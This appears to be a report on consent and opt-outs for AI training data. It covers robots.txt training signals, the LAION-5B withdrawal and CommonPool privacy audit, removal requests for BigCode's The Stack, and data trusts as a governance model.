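Website owners have so far been able to keep pages out of Microsoft's AI products with the NoArchive and NoCache tags. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so owners who miss the announcement will lose a working opt-out.

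Despite the companies backing it, the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and people submit more than 1,000 a year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The IETF's AI Preferences working group, set up in January 2025 to develop standards in this area, has not yet adopted Kelley's draft.

The group has been working on two drafts of its own. One of them, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines the uses that people can allow or refuse. The September 2026 version defines AI training as "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". (The learned parameters are the model's weights.) It has separate categories for search and for "AI use", which covers giving a page to a model when it answers a question. The group has not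 reached consensus on the text.

The other draft, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), sets out how to attach a preference to a page or file. It lets an owner refuse training with the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt, or with the same words in the server's response to a request. Kelley takes the definition of training from the vocabulary draft but replaces the new line with an ordinary robots.txt group. Many existing crawlers can already read an ordinary group, whereas Google's software, for example, skips robots.txt lines it does not recognise.

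### The case for the signal and the objections

The signal would spare site owners the tedium of listing each crawler in robots.txt. One group of lines would cover every participating developer's crawlers, including future ones, and an owner could refuse training without disappearing from search results. Cooper thinks the signal may become the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides, because the largest search and AI companies support it.

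Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called the companies' decision to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer also complained that the draft treats training as permitted until someone refuses. Under the draft, though, a website without a signal expresses no preference, and Keller and Thomson leave each developer to decide what to do then. Springer is still right about the likely effect, because developers that train on whatever nobody has refused will treat silence as permission.

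Compliance is also voluntary. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* uses that word, and Meta has not committed to the signal. Keller and Thomson write that their vocabulary does not "ensure that preferences are followed". The signal could matter more in the EU, where developers that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to respect machine-readable preferences, and a developer that relies on Article 4 has to respect a valid opt-out. Once four of the largest companies read the same line, another developer would find it hard to argue that the line is not machine-readable.

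Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the signal "window dressing", though he saw some value in it as one more control among many. He pointed out that the companies had not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. Developers can respect refusals in archived pages if they want to. The makers of the language model Apertus applied later refusals to older crawls, and Common Crawl publishes a registry of opt-outs.

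The signal also leaves out much of what publishers now worry about. It covers neither search nor the retrieval of pages to answer users' questions, although such retrieval has become an important part of some licensing deals. Cooper finds the omission of search striking, because Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare. Google's version does affect answers, because Google will treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended. A site that refuses training therefore also drops out of grounding in Gemini, which many owners may not want, and can return only by allowing Google-Extended, which permits training too. Microsoft lets owners decide on training and grounding separately.

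The definition of training also has a gap, because it covers only generative models, which produce text, pictures or other content. A company could train a face-recognition model on a site's photographs without going against the signal, even though the people in them might mind that more than the training of an image generator.

*One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) notes that publishers would have no way to verify that a company complies with the new signal. In this respect the signal is weaker than the old rules. If a site owner bans GPTBot and then finds it in the server's logs, the owner has evidence of a breach. The new signal governs how a page is used after a crawler fetches it, so a company that respects the signal may still request every page on the site. The logs would look the same whether or not the company left the pages out of its training data.

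## LAION-5B and CommonPool: datasets made of links

LAION-5B and CommonPool contain no pictures. Both are tables in which each row gives the web address of one picture, its caption and some measurements, and anyone who wants the pictures has to fetch them from the original websites. A row of LAION-5B has the fields that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe. The values here are invented:

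| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 4821907733 |
| Image address | example.com/holiday/beach.jpg |
| Caption | Anna and Tom at the beach |
| Width and height | 1024 × 768 |
| Match between picture and caption | 0.31 |
| "Unsafe" score (probability of sexual content) | 0.02 |
| Watermark score | 0.07 |

The match score comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers so software can compare them. LAION started with about 50 billion pictures from Common Crawl and discarded roughly 90 percent, mostly because their captions did not match them well enough.

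Researchers released CommonPool, a follow-up with 12.8 billion rows, in April 2023. Each row also includes a hash of the picture and the position of any faces that software found in it. LAION computed hashes for its own pictures in March 2023 because a link can later lead to a different picture, for instance if someone else buys the website's address. A developer can discard a downloaded file if its hash differs from the recorded one.

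Publishing links spares the makers from distributing billions of files, many of them under copyright, but the pictures are still easy to get. Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that ten computers running LAION's free download tool could fetch the whole dataset in a week.

### What deletion at the source achieves

Schuhmann and colleagues tell people who find a sensitive picture of themselves to ask the website to delete it, after which "it will be automatically removed from LAION-5B". They reason that deletion breaks the link. This gives a list of links an advantage over Common Crawl, which keeps its copy of a page after the website deletes the original.

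A row stays in the dataset after its link stops working. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links failed, although all of them had worked when the makers built the list. The captions and web addresses for those links were still in the dataset. One picture in the sample showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. Deleting that picture from the website would leave the name and condition in the dataset.

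A link can fail even when the picture is still online. About 35 percent of the failures were dead links, and in another 19 percent the website refused the request. Some of the refused pictures still opened in an ordinary browser, so the website had probably recognised and blocked the download script. One site that supplied 0.4 percent of the sample now shows a login screen. If the sample is representative, the full list has about 50 million links to that site.

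Deletion also does not remove copies of a picture that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts CommonPool, had counted 2.2 million downloads of the list and its smaller editions by the time of the audit. That figure does not show how many people then downloaded the pictures.

The same picture may also exist at another address. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a person's US social security number to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different image-hosting site. If the person had deleted the original post, the link would still have worked. Deleting a picture also doesn't affect a model already trained on it. LAION's claim is therefore true only of future downloads from the address where the picture was deleted.

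### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that someone outside Stanford had reported suspicious content to his team after failing to get anyone else to act.

Thiel's team could not legally look through the pictures for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They used the dataset's own scores to pick out entries that were likely to be sexual, then sent the addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. It uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff are allowed to view such images and could confirm them. As Thiel (2023) reports in *Identifying and Eliminating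 CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the team also used ordinary hashes, a search for similar entries and software that estimates whether an unknown picture shows abuse.

The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The confirmed images are about one in every 5.8 million entries. Thiel thought the true number might be two to five times what his team had found, partly because about 30 percent of the links they checked were already dead.

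LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the organisation concerned before they go public, so that it can fix the problem. The complaint has some merit, because people could keep downloading the dataset while Stanford finished its work.

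LAION had known of the risk for some time. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, as writing in a public chat about illegal images that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". LAION had filtered for them using its own software and a list of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child-protection organisation when it built the dataset, it could have filtered out every image already known to such groups.

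### The cleaned release

LAION did consult such organisations for the new version, Re-LAION-5B, which it released on 30 August 2024. C3P and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supplied hashes of the abuse images they knew of, and Thiel supplied hashes from his study. LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed in March 2023, so nobody had to open a suspicious link. The lists gave these results:

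| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links because some matched more than one list. The removed links include the 1,008 that Stanford's outside experts had confirmed.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes estimates of "many thousands", but it is an upper bound only for the images on these lists. The hashes LAION used match only exact copies, so they miss resized copies of known images, and the lists omit images that nobody has reported. Thiel's figure of two to five times as many is only a guess, but LAION's count does not disprove it.

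LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text, which reduced the remaining risk. It chose this threshold because nearly all the known abuse images scored above 0.99. A stricter edition leaves out about 176 million entries, including most adult sexual content.

LAION also removed 399 links to children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported, 41 in a first report and 358 in a second. Human Rights Watch counts 720 children in the photos it found, more than the number of links, presumably because some photos show several children. LAION says that only some of the 399 pictures contained private information, but that it removed all the matching links as a precaution. It does not explain what it counted as private. Hong and colleagues point out that under the GDPR, a photo of a recognisable face is personal data even without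 a name beside it.

### Cleaning the old copies

Anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B before the withdrawal still had the illegal links and perhaps the images. Publishing a list of the entries to delete would help these people clean their copies, but it would also lead others straight to images of child abuse. Thiel told Hendrix that this problem had made him less optimistic about repairing the dataset. Even an ordinary update would have exposed the links, because the platforms that host such datasets keep a public record of every change.

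LAION hid the illegal links among the 65 million other removals. The owner of an old copy compares it with the new table and deletes every entry that appears only in the old one, along with any picture downloaded from that entry, without learning which entries were illegal. Only 2,236 of the roughly 65 million deleted links are suspect, or about one in 29,000, and many of those are probably dead.

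The comparison narrows down where the illegal links are, since they made up only one entry in 2.6 million of the original dataset, but it reveals far less than a list of 2,236 addresses would. Researchers lose only about 1 percent of the data. The removal also covers the children's photos that Human Rights Watch reported, so the owner does not have to handle those separately.

This depends on people choosing to run the comparison. LAION can urge them to, but it cannot run it for them or check whether they have done it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central body hosts the pictures. People who want the new version must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research, which could help LAION contact them about later corrections.

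The comparison cannot clean a trained model either. In August 2024 Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before LAION's release, the company Runway had taken down from Hugging Face an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit images. By then many other models had been built from it, since anyone could download it and train it further. Thiel had estimated in December 2023 that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

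It is also unclear how much the abuse images contributed to what these models can do. Stability AI said it had filtered LAION's data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel said the first versions had nevertheless learned from both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content, and that a model can combine the two. He concluded in his report that the abuse images probably also had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly. A new model trained without the 2,236 links could therefore still produce such images if its training data included the other two kinds of picture.

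Some families' consent to a photo also changes over time. Human Rights Watch points out that, while a community is in mourning, many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photos of the person who died. A website can take a photo down for that period and restore it later, but a developer cannot do the same with a photo that a model has learned from. A later section covers machine unlearning, which includes methods for removing a photo's influence from a model.

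### The audit of CommonPool

CommonPool's makers knew that their list probably contained sensitive data, so their download tool blurs every face that their software detected, unless the user switches this off. To test how well such measures had worked, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small edition, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, and scaled up their findings to the full 12.8 billion.

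The researchers looked for résumés by running text-recognition software on the pictures and searching the results for terms such as "curriculum vitae". After discarding fake and illegible documents, they had 805 left. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a university, with a public profile or news article.

The sample is a thousandth of the full list, so the 168 résumés found in it suggest a total of about 168,000. Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues put the number between 136,000 and 200,000, and their summary gives the lower figure, "at least 136,000". The true number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the chosen terms and the count left out people with no public profile. Some résumés gave the person's race, a disability, the result of a background check or their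 children's birth dates.

The estimate for faces came from a random sample of 100,000 pictures. In 1,445 of them, Amazon's face-detection software found a face where CommonPool's had found none. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 854 showed real people, while the others were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, between 100 and 119 million pictures in the full list contain human faces that the download tool would leave unblurred.

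Most of the missed faces were small, so many of these people would be hard to recognise from the picture alone. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. In tests by CommonPool's makers, their software detected about 90 percent of faces, so among billions of pictures it misses millions of faces. Anyone can also use the published face positions, which were meant to protect privacy, to extract the faces from the pictures.

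### Opt-outs that people must discover

Hugging Face offers a tool, made by the company Spawning, that lets people search CommonPool for their information and ask for its removal. Hong and colleagues' objection to opt-outs applies here too, since people first have to discover that they are in the dataset. Then they have to find the right entry, which may be a copy on a website they have never visited. Even then, they have to contact every developer who has downloaded the picture, and no public record shows who those developers are.

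People who posted résumés to find jobs also had little reason to expect their use for AI, so they could hardly have refused it. Where Hong and colleagues could date a résumé's web address, it was usually from before 2022, when image generators were not yet widely known.

Better search tools would help, but they could also let strangers find someone's private images. Lapine found her medical photos by uploading a picture of herself to Have I Been Trained, and a stranger with her picture could have done the same. LAION used to run a similar search site, which has since gone offline. The code is still available, but most people lack the technical skill to run it.

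Hong and colleagues would rather put the burden on those who collect the data. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information from parts of their privacy laws. The researchers argue that a company scraping billions of pages has no reasonable basis for believing that each person meant to make the information public. They want lawmakers to exclude bulk scraping from the exemption unless the company can show that the person agreed to unrestricted reuse. That would be close to an opt-in requirement, and it would probably rule out most of CommonPool's pictures of people, because nobody asked those people for consent.

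### Does openness make things better or worse?

LAION's defenders can reply that all these problems were found only because the datasets were public. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that most companies collect pictures in much the same way but keep the results secret, so LAION-5B was the first such collection the public could examine. Human Rights Watch and Thiel, two of LAION's most prominent critics, say they could not have done their research on a closed dataset. Thiel suspects other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees.

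The reply is right about detection, because a closed dataset with the same abuse images would have attracted no report and no public demand to clean it. We therefore can't judge the quality of closed datasets from the lack of findings about them. Outsiders could also check the cleaned release, as Human Rights Watch did for the children's photos.

Publishing LAION-5B made its faults easier to find but harder to correct. A company that keeps its dataset to itself can delete a picture from every copy it has, whereas LAION lost control of its list as soon as people downloaded it. Publishing the list also gave far more people access to personal details. LAION and CommonPool's makers both said that their datasets were for research, but their licences allow commercial use.

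Outsiders could inspect a dataset without everyone being able to download it. A developer could, for example, let auditors search its data on its own computers, or let child-protection bodies compare its hashes with theirs. LAION recommends hash comparisons to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. The public would then have to trust the auditors, and the developer would have to give them access to all the data, including any parts it would prefer to hide.

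Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs may make developers more secretive, although they note that many companies had stopped disclosing their training data long before. LAION's experience gives developers a reason not to disclose theirs. LAION published its data, faced worldwide criticism and spent eight months on repairs, while companies with closed datasets never had to answer the same questions.

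## The Stack: opt-outs from a collection of public code

LAION began repairing its dataset after outsiders had found the faults. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, first released The Stack, a public collection of program code, in October 2022 and planned for removals from the start. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) says that BigCode wanted developers to decide for themselves whether models could learn from their code.

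The code comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Each project is kept in a repository, a folder that also records every past change. Many owners attach an open-source licence. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, lets anyone copy, change and sell the code with few conditions. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. Without a licence, the owner keeps all rights, and others generally need permission to reuse the code.

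### Three versions

For version 1, ServiceNow took 221 million repository names from a public log of GitHub activity and found 137 million of the repositories still accessible. Its software detected no licence in about 81 percent of repositories, and BigCode left those out, according to its *Dataset Card for The Stack*. BigCode included a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. Someone who copied another person's code into a project and labelled it MIT could therefore bring that code into the dataset.

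BigCode built version 2 from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects public source code. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that they changed the licence rule to also keep files in which their software found no licence. They left out copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how its authors felt about training. Oddly, the collection therefore excluded authors who had allowed reuse on conditions but included authors who had not allowed it at all.

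Hugging Face made version 3 without ServiceNow and returned to GitHub for the code. The crawl ended on 7 August 2025, and Hugging Face released the dataset in 2026 under the same licence rule as version 2. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a newsletter article about the release, points out that the public has no right to reuse files without a licence. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* labels each file "permissive" or "no_license", so developers can at least filter out the second group.

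| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Maker | BigCode | BigCode | Hugging Face |
| Source | GitHub | Software Heritage | GitHub |
| Full size | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Files with a permissive licence | Included | Included | Included |
| Files with no detected licence | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Copyleft files | Excluded since version 1.1 | Excluded | Excluded |

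Version 2 contains identifiers for the files, and users have to fetch the code itself from the archive. Under BigCode's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2*, anyone downloading it in bulk needs an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria, a French research institute. Anyone who trains a model must follow Software Heritage's principles for language models. Under these principles, developers should release the models openly, identify exactly which archived files they used and, where possible, let authors exclude their code before training begins. BigCode published the weights of its own model, StarCoder2, and the identifiers of its training files.

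Software Heritage's purpose, according to its *Content policy*, is to preserve software and support research on it. A developer who posts as mcc fears that AI training undermines this kind of work. mcc argues that people who would gladly see their code preserved are opting out of The Stack, so any future archive based on The Stack will lack their code. But opting out of The Stack does not remove code from Software Heritage's own archive, so the damage to preservation is limited unless developers start asking Software Heritage to delete their code too.

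### From search to removal

To opt out, a developer enters a GitHub username on a search page called "Am I in The Stack?" The page lists the repositories under that name and offers a link that drafts a removal request. The developer posts this on GitHub as an issue, a public entry in a project's list of tasks and complaints. BigCode's *Datasets* explains that the request can cover some or all of a developer's repositories, as well as their comments and recorded changes.

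The public request serves as proof of identity, because BigCode can check that the account posting it owns the repositories. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li et al., 2022) describes the original procedure, in which developers had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private repository and post the request there. They could remove either all of their public repositories or none.

BigCode queues the opt-out request and leaves the code out of the next release, but the code stays in the release that is already online. BigCode also stores the request so that the code doesn't return in later releases.

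The terms of versions 1 and 2 also cover copies already downloaded. To get the dataset, users must share their email address and agree to update their copy to "the most recent usable version". Under the version 1 terms, anyone who passes the dataset on must impose the same terms on the recipient. Common Crawl's opt-out registry imposes no such duty.

The duty is hard to follow in practice. The terms of version 1 refer users to a forum thread, *Latest version of The Stack*, for the current version, but the thread still listed no version in December 2025. Besides the opening post, it contained only a user's advertisement for a modified copy of part of the dataset, about 1.4 TB. BigCode also promised to notify users by email, so some may have learned of new versions that way. In another thread, *Queries for the latest usable version*, a user called kiyono asked whether developers had to retrain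 models built on an outdated release, but the thread contains no answer.

Version 3 has looser terms. Its licence allows anyone to share the dataset if they credit the source, and Hugging Face does not require users to install later releases. It promises to remove opted-out repositories before each patch release (a corrected edition). By early August 2026, Hugging Face's counter showed 129,000 downloads of the training edition, and someone had uploaded a copy of data from that edition under another account.

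### How many people asked

By the time BigCode prepared the training data for StarCoder, the code-writing model it released in May 2023, 44 people had opted out of The Stack. The first nine had asked by 31 October 2022, four days after the dataset appeared. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that those nine owned 299 repositories. Of these, 161 were not in the dataset because they had no permissive licence, and BigCode removed the other 138.

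For version 2, BigCode set a deadline of 20 November 2023 for opt-out requests and removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These repositories contained 22,066 files, while the finished training set had more than 500 million. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a later participant counted over 1,700 requests on GitHub and thought BigCode had not acted on the earliest ones.

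These counts mix people, organisations and requests, so they don't give an exact growth rate. They are very small compared with the 224 million repositories in version 3, but most of the owners may never have heard of the dataset. In early 2023 BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mainly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. BigCode found these people through a research institute and two open-technology events, where support for sharing is probably above average.

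Some developers who opted out told BigCode they wanted inclusion to be opt-in or wanted to be paid. Others feared legal liability if a model's output could be traced to them, thought their code was too poor to learn from, or had left personal information in it.

### A request from March 2023

Suppose a developer with a permissively licensed Python project asked for its removal on 1 March 2023. Version 1.2, which BigCode published later that month, covered only requests made by 9 February. At the time BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, so the developer could have expected the code to be gone by the summer.

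No such update came. In July 2026, the card for the deduplicated edition, which BigCode recommends for training, still ended at version 1.2. An August 2026 copy of the main card, on another company's gateway to Hugging Face, also lists version 1.3, which leaves out repositories whose owners requested removal before 29 July 2026. If that entry is right, the request went unfulfilled in this line of releases for more than three years and four months, enough time for 13 updates under the original plan.

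Version 2 was quicker, since its deadline fell in November 2023. The developer's code should therefore have been missing from version 2 while Hugging Face still offered it in version 1.2:

| Release or model | Requests taken into account | Is the developer's code in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.2 (2023) | Up to 9 February 2023 | Yes |
| StarCoder (2023), trained on version 1.2 | Up to 9 February 2023 | Yes |
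| Version 2 and StarCoder2 (2024) | Up to 20 November 2023 | No |
| EngGPT2 (2026), trained partly on data from version 1.2 | Up to 9 February 2023 | Yes |
| Version 1.3 (2026) | Before 29 July 2026 | No |

An old release can stay in use after a newer one comes out. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on StarCoderData, the cleaned edition of version 1.2 that BigCode made for StarCoder. The paper praises The Stack's regular updates for "ensuring ongoing respect for contributors' opt-out preferences", but gives February 2023 as the cut-off for the data it used. An opt-out request can therefore be more than two years older than a model and still have no effect on it.

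BigCode had planned to stop distributing The Stack in its current form and to restrict its use, including for training new models, if it could no longer maintain the dataset. It did neither in the years without an update, and Hugging Face reported about 20,000 monthly downloads of the deduplicated edition in July 2026.

Version 1.3 also removes the repositories of users and organisations that are no longer on GitHub. This helps people who have closed their accounts and so can't use them to post a request. Making a repository private on GitHub does not remove it from the dataset. Willison (2024) notes in *Reviewing your history of public GitHub repositories using ClickHouse* that in March 2024 developers reported finding private repositories through the search page. The owners probably made these repositories private after they were copied.

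### The complaint about StarCoder2

A developer called arborelia complained about version 2 of The Stack in *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the dataset's Hugging Face page. The search page showed arborelia's repositories as present in version 2.0.1 and removed from version 2.1. But the removal did not affect version 2.0.1, which Hugging Face was still distributing, or StarCoder2, which BigCode had trained on that version.

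Another user replied that arborelia's repository was small and would probably be removed soon, and offered to leave it out when training their own models. BigCode's maintainers did not reply in that thread or in a second one arborelia opened on the page of an earlier StarCoder model.

BigCode has a partial defence, because any developer has to finalise the training data before training starts, so some requests will always come too late. The terms require users to update their copy of the dataset but do not mention existing models. Hughes and colleagues also concede that removing specific information from a trained model "remains an open technical challenge", which a later section takes up. These points do not explain why Hugging Face kept offering version 2.0.1 if a release without arborelia's code was ready.

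### Is a permissive licence consent to training?

Arborelia also objected that version 2 includes code without a licence, and that copyright is not an opt-out system. For the unlicensed files, BigCode and Hugging Face cannot argue that the author agreed by choosing a licence, so they would need another legal basis, such as a copyright exception.

The question is harder for permissively licensed code. Hughes and colleagues argue that people who choose an open-source licence often want others to reuse their work widely. Other dataset makers rely on the same reasoning. *Long Code Arena* (2024), which introduces tests for code models, states that its makers did not notify developers or ask for their consent, but collected only permissively licensed code.

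Members of NixOS, a project that develops a Linux-based operating system, debated opting out of The Stack in July 2026 in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. One contributor did not consent to having their work included. Another replied that NixOS uses the MIT licence, which permits people to deal in the software "without restriction". They thought programmers should assume their worst enemy will use whatever they release, and should choose another licence if they cannot accept that.

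This is a strong argument about copyright. A licence would be of little use if a programmer could add exceptions after people had begun to rely on it. The MIT licence also has no exception for machine learning, and users should not have to guess which lawful uses the programmer would dislike.

Many programmers chose their licences before anyone trained models on code at this scale. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, is some 20 years old. A participant in the *Opt-out form* discussion compares this with medical research, where people must understand the likely consequences before they agree to take part. On this view, programmers who used such licences gave legal permission for reuse but not informed consent to training. Hughes and colleagues accept part of this argument. They offer the opt-out because many licences predate such models.

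A licence also doesn't establish consent from everyone whose data is in the code, because repositories can contain the names, email addresses and passwords of people who had no part in choosing it. BigCode used software to mask such details in StarCoder's training data, and Hugging Face did the same for the training edition of version 3. The full edition of version 3 contains the files as they were on GitHub, including any personal details.

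In the same discussion, Clem, from Hugging Face, defended The Stack as a "practical middle ground" that was more open than secretly copying all of GitHub. A critic called this a false choice because BigCode could have asked for permission. BigCode could have built an opt-in dataset, though it would probably have been much smaller. Clem's comparison shows that The Stack treats developers better than a secret dataset would, but that is a weak reason to call it "consensual", as Clem did.

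### Attribution

Even if a permissive licence allows training, its conditions apply unless the law makes permission unnecessary. The MIT licence requires anyone who distributes the software, or a "substantial" portion of it, to include the copyright notice. A model that reproduces a long passage of code does not normally include it.

Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause for this reason. This is hard to reconcile with the dataset's terms, which require users to follow attribution clauses "when relevant", or with the MIT licence's notice requirement. BigCode also built tools that let a programmer check whether a model's output matches code in the training data. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) warn that these tools search only the data used for that model and that the faster of the two can produce false matches. The tools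 also help only if the programmer uses them.

If the same file appears in several repositories, the provenance record in version 1 lists only the first in alphabetical order, which may belong to someone who copied the file. Version 3 gives each file's repository, exact snapshot and detected licences.

The NixOS contributor argued that this still leaves users to find the copyright notice themselves. Another participant doubted that models often reproduce enough code to count as a substantial portion. A third cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court called training on copyrighted works "quintessentially transformative", a point in favour of fair use. If courts apply that reasoning to code, AI developers in the US may not need the licence to train on it, but this would not show that the code's authors had given permission.

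### Code with many authors

The NixOS contributor could not opt out, even for their own work. BigCode accepts opt-out requests only from a repository's owner, here the NixOS organisation, so the contributor had to ask someone with the right access to make one. A participant put the matter on the project's steering committee agenda. That participant hoped the code would stay in The Stack, because models trained on it would be better at helping people use NixOS.

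Letting the owner decide is practical because GitHub already gives owners control of the repository and BigCode can check ownership automatically. It also stops one contributor from withdrawing a project that hundreds of others want to share. Removing only the lines one person wrote would often leave files that no longer work. But an owner who does nothing effectively agrees on behalf of every contributor, and an owner who opts out also withdraws the work of contributors who were happy to have it included.

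Open-source licences also allow anyone to copy a project into a new repository, and the original owner's opt-out request does not cover that copy. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Version 3 could help to close it, because its full edition identifies each file by a hash and lists every repository that contains the same file. Hugging Face could use this list to find exact copies when somebody opts out. It would then have to decide whether the original author's refusal outweighs the wishes of someone who copied the code lawfully and wants to keep sharing it.

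## Data trusts and registered data intermediaries

In The Stack, a repository's owner decides for everyone who contributed code and has no duty to consult them. A data trust also puts one party in charge of many people's data, but the law obliges that party to act in their interest. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed such trusts to correct an imbalance between companies, which hold data about millions of people and can pay experts to exploit it, and individuals, few of whom have the time or knowledge to use their legal rights. Europeans had been able to request a copy of their data for over 15 years, yet some large organisations reported never having received a request.

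### How a data trust would work

A trustee ordinarily holds something valuable, such as land or a bank account, for the benefit of other people. In a data trust, the trustee would hold people's rights under the GDPR, including the rights to obtain a copy of their data (access), move it to another service (portability) and have it deleted (erasure). Lawyers disagree about whether data can be property, but Delacroix and Lawrence argue that this doesn't matter because a trust can hold rights that are not property.

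Trustees owe the members undivided loyalty. They may receive a fee, but they may not profit from the data or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sues, the trustees must prove that they acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to place a duty of loyalty on the companies that collect the data. A company that must earn as much as possible for its shareholders would be like a doctor who gets a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

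Suppose a social network changes its terms so that it can train AI models on users' posts. A single user can accept the terms or leave, but a trust with a million members could demand better terms and, if the network refused, ask it to erase all their data. Delacroix and Lawrence compare such trusts to the land societies of 19th-century Britain, which helped people without property acquire the land they needed to qualify to vote.

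They want many trusts to compete, each with its own terms. One might share health data freely with researchers, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might keep risks as low as possible. Members could switch trusts when their views changed.

Two gaps in the law hinder data trusts. First, the right to erasure has exceptions, for example when a company has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data. Second, the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain or go to court for them, but does not mention authorising anyone to request access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that a data trust would need new legislation.

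### Trusts, cooperatives and commons

Porcaro (2021), in *In Trust, Data*, complains that "data trust" has become a "catch-all brand" for arrangements that may have nothing to do with trust law. Two similar forms are the data cooperative, which its members own as they would a credit union, and the data commons, in which the people who produce and depend on a resource make its rules.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) bases its definition of a commons on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that arrangements that last tend to have clear rules about who belongs and to let most people affected by the rules help change them. By this standard LAION-5B is not a commons, because the people in its pictures have no say in its rules.

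| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Data commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A trustee, under the trust's terms | The members, often by vote | The community, under rules it can change |
| Who can leave | Any member, who can then join another trust | Any member, under the cooperative's rules | Depends on the community's rules |
| What happens to a leaver's data | The trust withdraws it as far as the law allows | Depends on the cooperative's rules | May stay if others have built on it |

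The forms can overlap. A trust whose terms require the trustee to consult members continually works much like a cooperative with an added duty of loyalty. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the TRANSFER Data Trust as a cooperative, despite its name. A gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists, who formed the cooperative. Each studio keeps its own archive, with backups at other studios, and the members vote on governance every quarter. They can withdraw their work from the archive, but not from a model already trained on it.

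### The Choral Data Trust

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst tried some of these ideas for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in 2024. They wrote a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs across the UK singing from it. At each session, eight microphones picked up soloists, four picked up the room and another captured sound from all directions. The full dataset is about 240 GB, according to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card*. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI helped the artists train models on the recordings.

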